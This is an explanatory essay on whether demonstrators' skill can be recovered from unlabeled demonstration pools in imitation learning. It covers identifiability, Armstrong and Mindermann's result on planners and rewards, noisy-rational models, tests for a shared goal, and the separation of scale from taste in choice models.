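# Telling Which Demonstrators Are More Skilled Without Quality Labels

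## What it means to recover skill from unlabeled demonstrations

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task by copying recorded examples of someone doing it. Engineers use it when they cannot easily define a score for good performance, or when learning by trial and error would cost too much or put people at risk, and both reasons apply to driving.

Suppose a company wants a car to drive itself across a town and has recordings of forty local people driving the route. Each driver is a *demonstrator*, though a demonstrator can also be software. At every instant the car is in a *state*, which consists of its position and speed, the traffic around it and the colour of the lights. The driver responds with an *action*, such as braking or turning the wheel. A driver's *policy* gives the probability that they take each action in each state. The *reward function* assigns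 a number to every action in every state, high for smooth progress and very low for hitting a cyclist. The optimal policy yields the most total reward over the trip.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, fits a single policy to all the recordings as though one good driver had made them, so it copies the tailgaters along with everyone else. Large collections of demonstrations usually come from crowds, as Beliaev, Shih and colleagues point out in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022). One robotics dataset, RoboTurk, has 54 contributors. The abilities of people in these crowds vary, and often nobody has measured them.

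An *unlabeled pool* is a collection of demonstrations that records states, actions and who gave each demonstration, but no rewards, scores, rankings or outcomes. If the demonstrations are driving videos, an analyst who counts a dented bumper against the driver is using a label the pool doesn't contain, namely the judgement that dents are bad.

### Why the names matter

Beliaev and colleagues use chess to explain why it helps to know who gave each demonstration. An archive of games may record who played each game but not the players' ratings. Some players may be grandmasters and others novices, and an analyst who can gather all of one player's moves has a chance of telling the two groups apart. Without the names, the analyst has a mixture of good and bad moves that can't be sorted by player.

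Removing names from demonstrations can hide how the demonstrators differ. Suppose drivers at a junction can take the ring road or go through the centre. Half the town's drivers take the ring road on 90% of mornings and the other half on 50%. An analyst with one anonymous trip per driver can learn only that 70% of trips use the ring road, which would also be true if every driver took it on 70% of mornings. With two trips from each driver, grouped in pairs, the analyst also sees that both trips use the ring road in 53% of pairs. Identical drivers would give 49%, so the analyst can rule them out. But a town where four-fifths of drivers take the ring road on 80% of mornings and the other fifth on 30% would also give 70% and 53%. The analyst can distinguish these two towns with three trips per driver, because all three use the ring road in 42.7% of cases in the first town and 41.5% in the second.

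*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) gives the general rule. A mixture of m sources has only one explanation with m or fewer sources if the observations come in groups of 2m − 1, each group from a single source. With groups of 2m − 2, some mixtures have several such explanations. Each group must consist of repeated draws from one fixed distribution, which for a driver means returning to the same state. If every recording has the driver's name on it, the pool meets that requirement wherever drivers pass the same junction daily. The result is a set of distinct habits, with no indication of which one is good.

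Knowing which demonstrator gave each demonstration also makes a practical difference to learning. Beliaev and colleagues placed three small grid-world tasks in succession and simulated three demonstrators, each an expert in one task and almost random in the other two. Their method, which estimates each demonstrator's expertise while it learns a policy, averaged a reward of 0.70 out of a possible 1. Without the identities, it averaged 0.10, the same as behavioural cloning. When all three demonstrators were competent at every task, the method scored 0.89 with identities and 0.87 without. The simulated demonstrators erred in exactly the way the method assumes, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about human pools, but its direction matches the calculation above.

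Knowing who made each recording does not reveal how skilled they are. In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied how to sort items into two classes without any labeled examples. They proved that one unlabeled set does not allow an unbiased estimate of an arbitrary classifier's error. Two sets do, if the share of positive items differs between them and the analyst knows both shares as well as the share in the population of interest. Unlabeled data alone cannot supply these shares. If each driver's recordings form one set and "positive" means good driving, the share of positives in each set is that driver's skill level.

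### Skill and the numbers that stand in for it

*Skill* means how well a demonstrator's behaviour serves the true goal of the task. A driver's skill, for example, is the average reward their policy would collect under the true reward function. No pool of demonstrations contains this quantity, so each method estimates a parameter of its own instead.

Beliaev and colleagues give each demonstrator an expertise level r between 0 and 1, which may vary from state to state. The demonstrator takes an action with probability r × Q + (1 − r)/k, where Q is the probability that the optimal policy gives to that action and k is the number of available actions. At r = 1 the demonstrator follows the optimal policy, and at r = 0 they choose at random. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each state-action pair comes from either the optimal policy or a single inferior policy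 that all the demonstrators share. They define a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that a given pair of theirs came from the optimal policy.

Either number can rank demonstrators wrongly. Suppose the best route takes 20 minutes. One driver always takes a route that lasts 21. Another takes the best route nine times in ten and spends 50 minutes on the road the tenth time, for an average of 23. The first driver is better if the goal is a short journey, but the share of optimal choices is 0 for the first driver and 0.9 for the second. The parameter ranks people correctly only where mistakes are about equally bad, or where people who make more mistakes also make worse ones.

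### Identifiability and estimation error

A shortage of data is one of two things that can stop an analyst from learning a parameter. Suppose two drivers pick the correct lane 80% and 81% of the time, and the analyst has a record of which lane was correct. After 1,000 passes each, chance moves each observed rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the drivers. After a million passes each, the error falls to about 0.04 points and the gap is clear.

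More data does not remove the other obstacle. Suppose one driver always takes the ring road, another always takes the centre, and nobody has told the analyst which is better. The hypothesis that the first driver is the skilled one predicts the same recordings as the hypothesis that the second is.

Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* when the distribution of the data determines its value. Two values that produce the same distribution are observationally equivalent. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) frames the question as what one could learn from unlimited amounts of the kind of data one has. This question comes before estimation, because no estimator can converge on the true value of a parameter that is not identifiable. Collecting more observations does not help, because, as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) proves, two parameter values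 that give the same distribution for one observation also give the same distribution for any number of independent observations.

The definition also applies to features of a parameter. In the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability*, Franklin M. Fisher considers a measurement whose average is the difference between two unknown quantities. The data determine the difference but not the quantities themselves, since both could rise or fall by the same amount without changing it. Similarly, a pool of demonstrations may reveal something about skill, such as who ranks above whom, without determining each demonstrator's skill level.

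Fisher warns that rounding can hide this problem from anyone who uses software to solve it. If rounding changes the coefficients in the example from exactly 1 to 0.99 and 1.01, the program returns a separate estimate for each quantity, although the data contain no information about them. The variance of each estimate is about 2,500 times that of the difference. Getting a skill score from a program therefore doesn't show that the skill was identifiable.

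Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, meaning every assumption about how the data came about. Concluding from the pool that Anna drives better than Ben therefore depends on certain assumptions as well as the pool itself. These assumptions need not hold exactly. For systems of economic equations, Fisher showed that when an equation is identifiable under the correct assumptions, small departures from them lead to only small errors in the estimates. It is less clear how far this result applies to models of demonstrators, and it doesn't help when an assumption is badly wrong.

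### What a pool can settle

A pool of demonstrations can determine the demonstrators' skill levels completely, partly or not at all. For three drivers whose true levels are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the model's scale, the table lists the values that would fit unlimited data equally well.

| What the data fix | Values that fit equally well | What the answer is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute levels | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 only | Judging whether the best driver is good enough |
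| Levels up to scale | Any common multiple, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | Saying that one driver's level is twice another's |
| Order | Any falling triple, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Choosing whom to copy |
| Order up to reversal | Any falling or rising triple, such as 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Choosing whom to copy, once someone says which end is the good one |
| Nothing | Every triple | No comparison at all |

The second row describes the model of Beliaev and colleagues at a single junction. If the optimal policy takes the ring road 90% of the time and two drivers have expertise 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives ring-road rates of 82% and 66%. It gives the same rates if the optimal policy takes the ring road 82% of the time and the drivers have expertise 1 and 0.5. The first driver is twice as expert as the second in both cases, but nobody can tell from the rates whether the first driver is perfect. Beliaev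 and colleagues prove that within their model, if two sets of expertise levels fit the same behavior, they differ in any given state by the same ratio for every demonstrator. They can rule out this ambiguity only under further conditions, one of which is that the analyst already knows how the skills needed in different states relate.

Sometimes skill estimates deserve credit only for putting demonstrators in the right order. Beliaev and colleagues also fitted their model to king-and-pawn endgames from an online chess site, with the players sorted into five groups by rating. From the weakest group to the strongest, the estimated expertise was 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is right, though the top two groups are almost level, and the researchers themselves treat the order as the finding. This test is easier than ranking an unsorted pool of players, because the players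 were already grouped by rating and the model only had to put five large groups in order.

The method of Pan and colleagues can settle on a mirror image in which each expertise level is one minus its proper value, so that the worst demonstrator looks best. They catch this by asking an expert to check a handful of state-action pairs. The bottom row applies to any pool until the analyst assumes something about how behaviour relates to the goal, because any habit is correct under some reward function.

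How far down the table one can go depends on the use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this *ambiguity tolerance* in the parallel problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations even with infinite data, but someone who wants only an optimal policy can accept any of them that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Likewise, a company that wants one good driver to copy doesn't need absolute skill levels, but it does need them to decide whether even its best driver is safe enough to copy.

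### How demonstrations differ from labels

Statisticians have long estimated skill without an answer key in a simpler setting, where several people label the same items, such as doctors reading the same X-rays. Beliaev and colleagues give three reasons why this approach doesn't automatically extend to demonstrations.

Every doctor sees the same X-ray films, but two drivers may never encounter the same state. A courier who works at rush hour brakes hard more often than a pensioner who drives on Sunday mornings, and the difference may have nothing to do with skill.

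A driver's actions change the situations they face next, whereas a doctor's reading of one X-ray has no effect on the next X-ray. A driver who follows too closely causes emergencies that careful drivers never face, and may steer out of them very well. The pool of demonstrators contains nobody to compare that driver with in those emergencies, and the mistake that matters is following too closely several seconds earlier.

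Two demonstrators can choose different actions in the same state without either making a mistake, because an optimal policy can spread its probability over several actions. For example, if both roads at a fork take twelve minutes, two drivers who always choose different roads may both be driving perfectly. By contrast, when two doctors disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, at least one of them is wrong.

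The running example leaves out these complications so that each can be added back separately. Three demonstrators, A, B and C, face the same 1,000 states. Each state has one right action and one wrong one, and no choice affects which state comes next. A is right in 90% of the states, B in 80% and C in 60%. The analyst sees all 3,000 choices and who made each one, but doesn't know these percentages or which action is right in any state. If the three make errors independently and most of them are better than chance, the analyst can recover all three percentages from how often each pair agrees.

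## Why behaviour alone never shows who is skilled

The example of A, B and C works only because of its two assumptions. Without them, any of the three could be the best demonstrator and the 3,000 recorded choices would look the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the reason, in a result about a single person.

### Planners and rewards

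Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into two unseen parts, the reward function and the *planner*, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. If Anna wants to arrive early but always underestimates the traffic, her wish belongs to the reward function and her misjudgement to the planner. The planner contains all of a person's competence and biases, so a claim about skill is largely a claim about the planner.

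A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows π in every state, to rule out lack of data as a problem. They also assume that policies are deterministic, so a person always does the same thing in the same state.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. It also shows that for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. The first result holds because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Suppose Anna takes the ring road every morning. She may want to arrive early, sit in traffic or see the harbour. Each wish fits her behaviour if her planner sends her to the ring road whatever she wants.

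Nobody would seriously propose such a planner, but it is only one of the candidates. The paper's Lemma 6 gives three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. In the *indifferent* pair, the planner always returns π and the reward is zero everywhere, so Anna wants nothing and drives by rote. In the *greedy* pair, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action Anna takes and 0 for any other, so she always does exactly what she wants. In the *anti-greedy* pair, the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for Anna's action and 0 for any other, so she does the worst possible thing at every junction. Her recordings are the same in all three cases, but her skill ranges from perfect to abysmal.

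Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of Hume's point that no description of what is settles what ought to be. It also creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal. A theorem they borrow from Everitt and colleagues implies that, for every policy an imitator adopts, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the largest shortfall any policy could have.

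### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this preference isn't enough for the analyst to identify the right theory. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

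Whatever the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function is, two short routines can convert it into the indifferent pair. The first runs the planner on the reward function to obtain the policy, and the second wraps that policy in an indifferent planner and attaches a reward of zero. The indifferent pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of these routines. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length.

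Reversing the signs of a planner and reward pair (p, R) is simpler still. The negated planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it takes only a few more symbols to write down. It may even take fewer. For example, a program that picks the route with the smallest travel time could describe a sensible driver who maximises minus travel time. With one minus sign fewer, it could equally describe a driver who loves long journeys but always chooses the quickest route.

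Armstrong and Mindermann prove Theorem 1 and Lemma 6 outright. They first state the simplicity claims in a form they call semi-formal, because the claims refer to a "reasonable" computer language. They then prove precise versions (Propositions 7 and 8) for any language in which the conversions above have complexity at most some constant c, but leave it to intuition whether c is small enough to make a language reasonable. Some such restriction is needed because the claims are false in a language designed so that the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

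Hypotheses of "comparable complexity" can also have very different prior odds. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit gap means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The theorem allows such a gap if c is ten or more. But we can't rely on the gap to favour the truth, since measuring complexity in a different language could reverse it.

It is only a conjecture that the pair people would accept as the right account of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic planner has to specify a great deal, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that long efforts to find a simple account have failed. These arguments show that the right pair is complex, but not that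 anything shorter generates the same behaviour. If Anna's driving comes from a wish to arrive early and a set of particular habits, the shortest program for her driving may contain that wish and those habits. The right pair would then be about as simple as any other. This objection weakens the conjecture but doesn't affect the sign reversal, which adds almost no complexity to whichever pair one starts from.

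Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair still has close to the lowest complexity when the measure also counts running time. Penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair, and penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent one. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In his introduction to Armstrong's informal account of the argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof does not clearly carry over to regularisation, but he takes it as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

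### From one demonstrator to a pool

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one human at a time. They do not extend their result to a pool of demonstrators, but the extension follows quickly from the greedy pair.

Suppose demonstrator i has a deterministic policy, and the reward function R_i gives 1 for taking the action i would take in that state and 0 otherwise. Demonstrator i then gets the maximum reward at every step, and anyone who acts differently from i in a state they reach gets less. By Theorem 1, for each of the other demonstrators, some planner maps R_i to their observed policy. The behaviour of the whole pool is therefore consistent with everyone having the reward function R_i and only i fully maximising it. The same construction works for every other demonstrator.

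Suppose five drivers each approach four traffic lights that have just turned amber, and what a driver does at one light doesn't affect the next. Anna brakes at all four, Ben at the first three, Cara at the first and third, Dev only at the third, and Ed at none. The table gives each driver's total reward under five possible goals.

| Goal pays 1 for each choice that matches | Anna | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ed |
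|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara's | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ed's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each row comes with planners that reproduce all twenty choices exactly. The recordings are therefore equally probable under every row, so they don't change an analyst's view about which row is right. The top and bottom rows completely reverse each other. Anyone who knows the traffic rules will favour Anna's row, but that knowledge doesn't come from the recordings.

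Cara is not a safe compromise, even though she scores at least 2 in every row, because the table lists only five goals. A goal that rewards every choice except hers would give her a score of zero, and it fits the behaviour just as well.

Every row of the table already assumes that all demonstrators want the same thing, so that assumption does not remove the problem. Without it the problem is worse, because each driver can have a private reward function that their own choices maximise. All five drivers are then perfect and cannot be ranked by skill.

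Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, just as it didn't with Anna alone. Any complete account of the pool has to encode what all five drivers do. Naming one of them as the standard then adds less than three bits, and a short routine turns that driver's choices into a reward function. The five accounts, each with a different driver as the standard, are therefore about equally long. An account based on the true goal could be shorter than all five, but only if the goal helps compress the drivers' behaviour, for example because their mistakes follow a common pattern. That is a substantive assumption about how people err, and the analyst has to supply it.

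The construction is weaker for demonstrators who vary their choices. If Anna always brakes at a light, Ed never does and a third driver brakes half the time, no reward for braking or for driving on makes the third driver better than both of the others. The third driver can only tie with them, if braking and driving on earn the same reward. Theorem 1 was stated for deterministic policies, and the claim that *every* member of a pool could be the single best one needs the same restriction. The sign reversal can still turn the best demonstrator into the worst, even when demonstrators vary their choices.

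### Why more tasks do not help

The older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, are milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, is harmless because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Another old ambiguity concerns where the value of an action comes from. Researchers often assume a *noisy-rational* demonstrator, one whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. Under this model, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. A driver who takes the ring road on 90% of mornings and the centre on 10% must value the ring road more by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The choices do not show whether the driver enjoys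 the ring road itself or the place it leads to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity: the data fix the reward only up to a *potential*, a number Φ(s) attached to each state. For any Φ, the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

produces the same behaviour as r, where s′ is the next state, E is the average over what that state might be, and β is the weight the driver puts on the next step relative to this one. In effect, the driver receives a bonus on reaching a place and pays it back on leaving.

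Observing a demonstrator in new environments can narrow down which rewards explain their behaviour. Suppose a driver always turns left at a fork, where the left road leads to the harbour. If engineers reroute the roads so that the harbour lies to the right, a rational driver who likes the harbour will turn right, while one who likes the left-hand road will keep turning left. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour across every possible arrangement of this kind resolves the ambiguity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists extra environments as one way to identify rewards more precisely.

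The method works because the driver is known to be rational. If the analyst doesn't know that, a driver who keeps turning left after the change may like the left-hand road, may want the harbour and not have noticed the change, or may be acting out of habit. Watching the driver in another thousand towns would not show which explanation is right. If the description of each state includes the town's name, all the towns form a single large environment, and Theorem 1 applies to it as it did to the small one. In the table, more towns mean more lights per driver and higher totals, but each driver still comes first in some row.

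Assuming that a person reasons the same way in every task rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily in each new town, but it still doesn't show who is skilled. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) make this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* and find that it isn't enough. If the demonstrator is optimal, the data from every task also fit a demonstrator who consistently minimises the negated reward. An analyst who accepted that explanation would build a system that pursued the worst possible outcome.

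### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some prior beliefs that did not come from observation alone, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. A follow-up essay, *Normative assumptions*, uses the term for any assumption that separates two pairs that generate the same policy, such as the assumption that when people express regret, their regret is accurate. An analyst who accepted this could count a driver's "I should have braked there" as evidence of a mistake. But people sometimes lie about their regrets, and an unlabeled pool wouldn't contain the remark anyway.

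People disagree about how many such assumptions an analyst needs. In the discussion below Armstrong's informal account, a commenter suggested using examples to rule out absurd goals. For instance, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich evidently didn't want to stab himself. Armstrong answered that any specific goal is easy to rule out, but so many goals simpler than the true one remain that the analyst ends up writing in the true goal by hand. The commenter replied that each example rules out a large share of the harmful goals. Neither had a formal result to support his estimate.

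Another option is to look inside the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. If she judged her chances by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she judged them by Bob's confident play, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which goal she has, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that. This might work for software demonstrators whose code is open to inspection, but recordings contain only states and actions.

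Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions in simulation. One is that the analyst knows the true reward function for some tasks and can learn from them how the demonstrator plans. The other is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They generated small grid worlds with seven rewarding or penalising squares and built twelve artificial demonstrators. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risk; each also had a version that acted with random noise. They trained a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner, then measured how much of the maximum reward they could obtain by planning for the inferred goal.

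Averaged over the demonstrators, the method with known rewards reached 89.5%. The method that assumed near-optimality, by first training the network to imitate an optimal agent, reached 86.4%, but only 2.6% without that initial training. Yet the version without the training predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls in the grid worlds, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version with the training. An analyst who chose between the two by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that failed to recover a useful goal.

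Both assumptions remain hard to use after these experiments. With an exact planner, Shah and colleagues could recover 98.1% of the reward from an optimal demonstrator, but with learned neural-network planners they recovered only about 86% to 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. No humans took part. When demonstrators differ in skill, assuming near-optimality also presupposes part of the answer, because the assumption can't hold for the people the analyst hopes to identify as poor. It would have to apply to the pool as a whole or to some identified members.

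Later work has made the route through known rewards more practical. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where both are known. Their method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a target, where the demonstrations were only gestures towards the target. On average, the method closed 82% of the distance to the target, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward and none for standard imitation methods. It also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from the wrong one.

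So even systematically wrong behaviour can reveal a goal if the analyst has seen how that kind of behaviour relates to known goals. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Their guarantee also requires new demonstrations to come from the same distribution as the training ones. A company could meet these conditions by having its drivers complete test routes with a stated aim, but that would give it a labelled dataset, and the guarantee would not cover a driver whose habits were unlike those in the tests.

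Two papers from 2026 show similar limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a demonstrator who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. Even this demonstrator's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state. Inferring how much worse the other actions are requires a further assumption, such as noisy rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers people whose wants and beliefs about the consequences of their actions are both unknown. Their choices cannot reveal both without restrictions, but they can reveal the beliefs if the analyst can treat the reward as known, as with a player who gains 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing.

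The example of A, B and C shows how added assumptions can exclude some explanations of the recordings. Suppose C, who is in fact the weakest, were always right. A would then be right in about 58% of the states and B in about 56%, because those are the rates at which they agree with C. If their errors were independent, A and B would agree with each other in about 51% of the states. In the recordings they agree in about 74%, so the assumption of independence excludes this explanation. It still allows right and wrong answers to be swapped, so that A, B and C succeed 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. That explanation predicts the same 74% agreement, and only the assumption that most demonstrators beat chance excludes it.

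Other methods make the same kind of exclusion by restricting their parameters. In the model of Beliaev and colleagues, expertise cannot fall below 0, so no demonstrator can choose the best action less often than someone acting at random. A model with a rationality parameter for each demonstrator does the same if it forbids negative values. Every positive result about unlabeled pools depends on some such assumption about how behaviour relates to the goal, and the resulting ranking is only as reliable as that assumption.

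## Check that the demonstrators share a goal

The first assumption to check is that the demonstrators have a *shared goal*, meaning they all pursue the same reward function and differ only in how well they do so. Under the noisy-rational model, a shared goal fixes how rational the demonstrators are relative to one another. It also has a consequence the analyst can look for in the recordings.

### What a shared goal fixes

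The noisy-rational model can also give each demonstrator i a *rationality parameter* β_i. The demonstrator then takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β_i Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the action's long-run value. A demonstrator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always takes the best action. The earlier formula for comparing two actions gains a factor of β_i:

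ln [P_i(a | s) / P_i(b | s)] = β_i × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The left side is the *log-odds* of a over b, which the analyst can estimate by counting choices. The right side is a product of two unknown numbers.

Suppose A and B pass the same two junctions many times and don't always choose the same way. The figures here replace their success rates in the running example. At the first junction, A takes the ring road 90% of the time, so the log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. This fits a parameter of 2.20 and a gap in value of 1 between the roads, but also a parameter of 0.22 and a gap of 10. We can't tell from A's choices alone whether A is a careful driver who sees a small difference or a careless one who sees a large difference.

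If B sees the same gap, dividing A's log-odds by B's cancels it and leaves the ratio of their parameters.

| | A takes the ring road | B takes the ring road | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | 90% (log-odds 2.20) | 75% (1.10) | 2 |
| Junction 2 | 80% (1.39) | 67% (0.69) | 2 |

A's rationality parameter is therefore twice B's, but the table doesn't determine the actual value of either. Parameters of 2 and 1 fit the table, and so do 200 and 100 if every value gap is 100 times smaller. Unless the analyst rules out negative parameters, −2 and −1 also fit if every gap changes sign, in which case A is the driver who more reliably takes the worse road.

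For decisions that stand alone, a higher β always means better choices on average, because the average value of a demonstrator's choices rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of those values, which is never negative. The model cannot represent a driver who almost always takes the best route but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake, because it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones.

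The analyst can also compare the losses from wrong turns. The value gap is about 1.6 times as large at the first junction as at the second (2.20 divided by 1.39). If the drivers pass both junctions equally often, B loses about twice as much through wrong turns as A does. The analyst still can't tell whether A loses seconds or hours.

### Testing the assumption

A single junction can't test whether the demonstrators share a goal, because any two percentages above 50% give some positive ratio. The second junction tests this because the ratio has to be the same there. If B took the ring road only 50% of the time at junction 2, B's log-odds would be zero and no ratio would fit both rows. B might then have a different goal from A.

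The test becomes much stricter as the pool grows. Forty drivers at 100 two-way junctions produce 4,000 log-odds, and the model must fit them all with 139 free numbers (40 parameters plus 100 value gaps, less one for the common scale).

Chance can distort the ratios in a small sample. With 100 recorded choices per driver at each junction, a 50% rate for B at junction 2 is only about 2.3 standard errors from the 67% that the other three rates predict. Chance would produce a discrepancy that large about one time in fifty, so an analyst who checks hundreds of junctions will find several by accident. The test also doesn't work for a driver who always makes the same choice, because the log-odds are infinite.

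When a ratio fails to hold, the analyst can't tell from that alone who has the unusual goal. With two drivers, it could be either one. With more, the analyst may find groups within which the ratios hold, and can then compare drivers within a group but not across groups. The largest group may still have the wrong goal. For example, if most drivers in the town tailgate to save time, the careful drivers will be the ones who don't fit the pattern.

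A ratio that changes between junctions doesn't prove that goals differ either, because the test assumes the noisy-rational model as well as a shared goal. Under the expertise model of Beliaev and colleagues, two drivers can share a goal and still have a changing ratio. If their expertise is 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio of their log-odds is 2.29 at a junction where the optimal policy takes the ring road 90% of the time, and 2.05 where it does so 70% of the time. In this model, the amounts by which their rates exceed chance have a constant ratio instead.

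### Tasks with many steps

The test relies on the value gap being the same for both drivers. But in a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the demonstrator does afterwards, so a driver who makes more mistakes has good reason to avoid difficult roads.

Suppose A and B both want the shortest journey. At a fork they can take the main road, which always takes 12 minutes, or a back road, which takes 10 minutes if they make an awkward turn and 20 if they miss it. A makes the turn 90% of the time and B 75%, so the back road takes A 11 minutes on average and B 12.5. A should therefore prefer the back road and B the main road. Making the turn saves 10 minutes, so their success rates imply parameters of 0.22 per minute for A and 0.11 for B. At these values, A takes the back road about 55% of the time and B about 49%. The ratio of their log-odds at the fork is −4, so an analyst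 who applied the test there would wrongly conclude that they want different things.

The usual version of the model for long tasks breaks the ratio in another way. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this version, in which the value of being in state s is

V_i(s) = (1/β_i) ln Σ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a))

with the sum taken over all actions. This is the average value of the demonstrator's choices plus a bonus for varying them, and the bonus is larger for demonstrators with a low β. In the example, the bonus makes the back road feel like 9.5 minutes to A and 7.4 to B. They take it 63% and 62% of the time, and the ratio is 1.07.

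An analyst can avoid the problem in this version by comparing whole journeys. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that when the outcome of every action is certain, the probability of a complete sequence of actions is proportional to exp(β_i × its total reward). A's log-odds of a successful back-road trip over a main-road trip are 0.44 and B's are 0.22, so the ratio is again 2. But this works only if drivers plan as though variety had a value of its own. If they minimise their average journey time, as in the first calculation, comparing whole journeys fails too. It is safer to use decisions whose consequences don't depend on later choices, such as the last turn before the destination.

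### How a different taste can pass for low skill

Economists who model consumer choice have argued about the same problem for decades. In their standard model, a traveller choosing between routes gives each one a score, a weighted sum of attributes such as time and cost. The weights are the traveller's *tastes*. Another number, the *scale*, multiplies the whole score and is low when factors outside the model strongly influence the choice. Scale corresponds to the rationality parameter, and the data determine only the product of scale and tastes.

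Some researchers hoped to separate differences in taste from differences in scale statistically. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) were responding to the argument that much of the apparent variety in tastes is variation in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, they developed a model with both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler models on ten data sets.

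Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, concluded that the two cannot be separated. They used a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between pairs of routes that differed in travel time and cost. A model in which people differed only in scale fit the data far better than one in which everyone was alike. However, the implied value of an hour saved fell from about 38 kroner to under 9, and Hess and Rose point out that some of the differences attributed to scale may have been differences in taste.

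Hess and Rose then compared two models of the same choices, using bell-shaped distributions for the logarithms of all the quantities. In one, people's scales differed, and their tastes for time and money varied independently. The other had no separate scale, but people who cared more about time also tended to care more about money. Each model had five parameters. Their fit, measured by log-likelihood, was nearly identical, at −9,326.45 and −9,326.70. Hess and Rose attribute the difference to simulation error, because the two models are mathematically the same. Earlier studies had found that adding a random scale improved the fit, and took this as evidence that people's scales differ. Hess and Rose showed that the improvement could come from the more flexible distribution that results from multiplying two random quantities.

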